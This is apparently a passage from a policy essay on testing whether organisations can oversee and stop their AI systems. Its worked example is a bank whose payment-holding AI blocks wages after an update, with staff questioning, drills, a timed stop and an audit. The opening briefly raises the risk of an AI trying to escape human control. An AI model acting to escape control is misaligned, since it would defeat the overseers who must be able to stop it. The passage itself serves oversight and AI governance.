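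Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence instead of asking the public to trust an assessor's judgement. This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a weaker one to testing an organisation's capacity for oversight, since an assessor can time how long an engineer takes to stop a system.

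### A programme for one bank

Few organisations will ever have six outsiders at their desks, but the bank with the payment-blocking AI could get some of the same benefits from a programme lasting about three months. Suppose its AI, which holds suspicious payments until someone releases them, starts holding people's wages after an update. To reach a safe state, the bank has to return to an older set of fixed rules and have staff check the largest payments by hand, because just switching the AI off would let fraudulent payments through.

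The assessor first questions five people separately, without warning and within half an hour: the night engineer, the fraud team's supervisor, a call-centre worker, the head of payments and the compliance officer. The assessor draws one of six possible faults at random and asks each person who can stop the system tonight, and how.

On the same day, the assessor picks one of the previous month's blocked payments at random. The bank has 72 hours to complete a proof drill on it, and the assessor then checks the file against the server's own records.

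Two weeks later, eight people take part in a tabletop exercise about the blocked wages. The assessor invites whoever was on duty on a randomly chosen night and the managers they would have called. At the end, participants write down predictions, such as that an engineer could restore the old rules within 15 minutes.

The fourth part tests that prediction. On a night the assessor chooses, an engineer who wasn't at the exercise has to stop a test copy of the system while it processes invented payments. The timing runs from the first alert until wages are going through under the old rules.

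The audit comes last, so that preparing for it doesn't warn staff about the other parts. Its main purpose is coverage. The auditor might, for example, find a second AI system that freezes whole accounts. The assessor should also draw the next year's tests from the resulting list of systems.

These times are rough estimates, not measurements:

| Part | What it adds | Bank staff time | Assessor time |
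|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions to five staff | Whether people know their own part | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| One reconstructed payment | Whether the records connect | 20 hours | 6 hours |
| Tabletop exercise | Gaps between teams, and predictions to test | 25 hours | 25 hours |
| Timed stop on a test copy | Whether the stop works, and how fast | 15 hours | 8 hours |
| Audit | Systems and risks the other parts missed | 80 hours | 100 hours |
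| Total | | 142 hours | 145 hours |

By these estimates, the audit takes 180 of the 287 hours and the other four parts take 107. If money is short, the bank could do a full audit every few years and repeat the other parts every year, unless its certificate or regulator requires more frequent audits. The estimate for the timed stop doesn't include building a test copy, which could take weeks. A bank that lacks a test copy needs it even more urgently for testing updates to its payment system.

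### When the results disagree

Suppose the audit is clean but the engineer can't stop the copy. The assessor should check whether the copy was accurate. If the engineer's account lacked a permission that it has on the live system, the test was faulty and the assessor should repeat it. If the copy was accurate, the assessor should conclude that the bank can't reliably stop this system, however good the audit was. Failing a fair test is strong evidence, and the auditor checked the ability to stop the system only indirectly.

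The bank should act before the next audit. It could limit how many payments the AI can hold without human approval, repair the fault, and repeat the test with a different engineer. The auditor should find out why the relevant checklist item passed. If the evidence was a record of a practice stop made before the last update, other items that relied on old records need checking too.

Averaging the results would hide the problem. If the bank got full marks on four parts and zero on the stop, it would still average 80 per cent. The English star ratings had this weakness. Bevan and Hood point out that a hospital with the top rating could contain a scandalously bad clinical service. The assessor should report each result separately and set a minimum for each essential ability.

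Other conflicts between the results call for different repairs. If the engineer stops the copy in four minutes but three of the five staff didn't know whom to ring, the switch works but the bank needs to fix how staff reach the engineer. If the tabletop exercise goes well but the stop takes two hours, the bank should plan for a two-hour stop. If everyone answers well and the stop works but nobody can rebuild the blocked payment, the bank can contain a fault but may be unable to explain to customers why it held their wages. If the bank passes every test but complaints about blocked payments keep rising, the assessor probably tested the wrong things.

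### Small firms and courts

The bank's share of this programme would occupy one person for almost four weeks. A letting agency with eight staff, which uses a bought AI tool to rank tenants' repair requests, couldn't spare that much staff time. A short checklist is a sensible place for such a firm to start. It might take an afternoon, and might prompt someone there to ask for the first time whether the supplier lets customers switch the tool off. The agency could then add two demonstrations, which together might take an hour. Staff could switch the tool off for ten minutes on a quiet morning, and find out why it ranked one leaking boiler below a broken blind.

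Regulators have a different reason to prefer checklists. They must treat firms equally and tell them the rules beforehand, and a court may ask them to justify a penalty. A bank fined for its night engineer's hesitant answer could object that another bank was asked an easier question.

This is a good argument against punishing firms for a single bad answer, but not against asking the question. A regulator can also make random tests fair by publishing how it draws cases, how it marks them and when a firm may retake a test. Bevan and Hood point out that the rules of a lottery can be public even though nobody knows the numbers in advance. The law could then require banks to be able to stop a payment system within a set time, and allow penalties for those that fail and then fail again after being given time for repairs. A bank might still challenge the accuracy of the clock, but it couldn't easily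 claim that it hadn't known the requirement.
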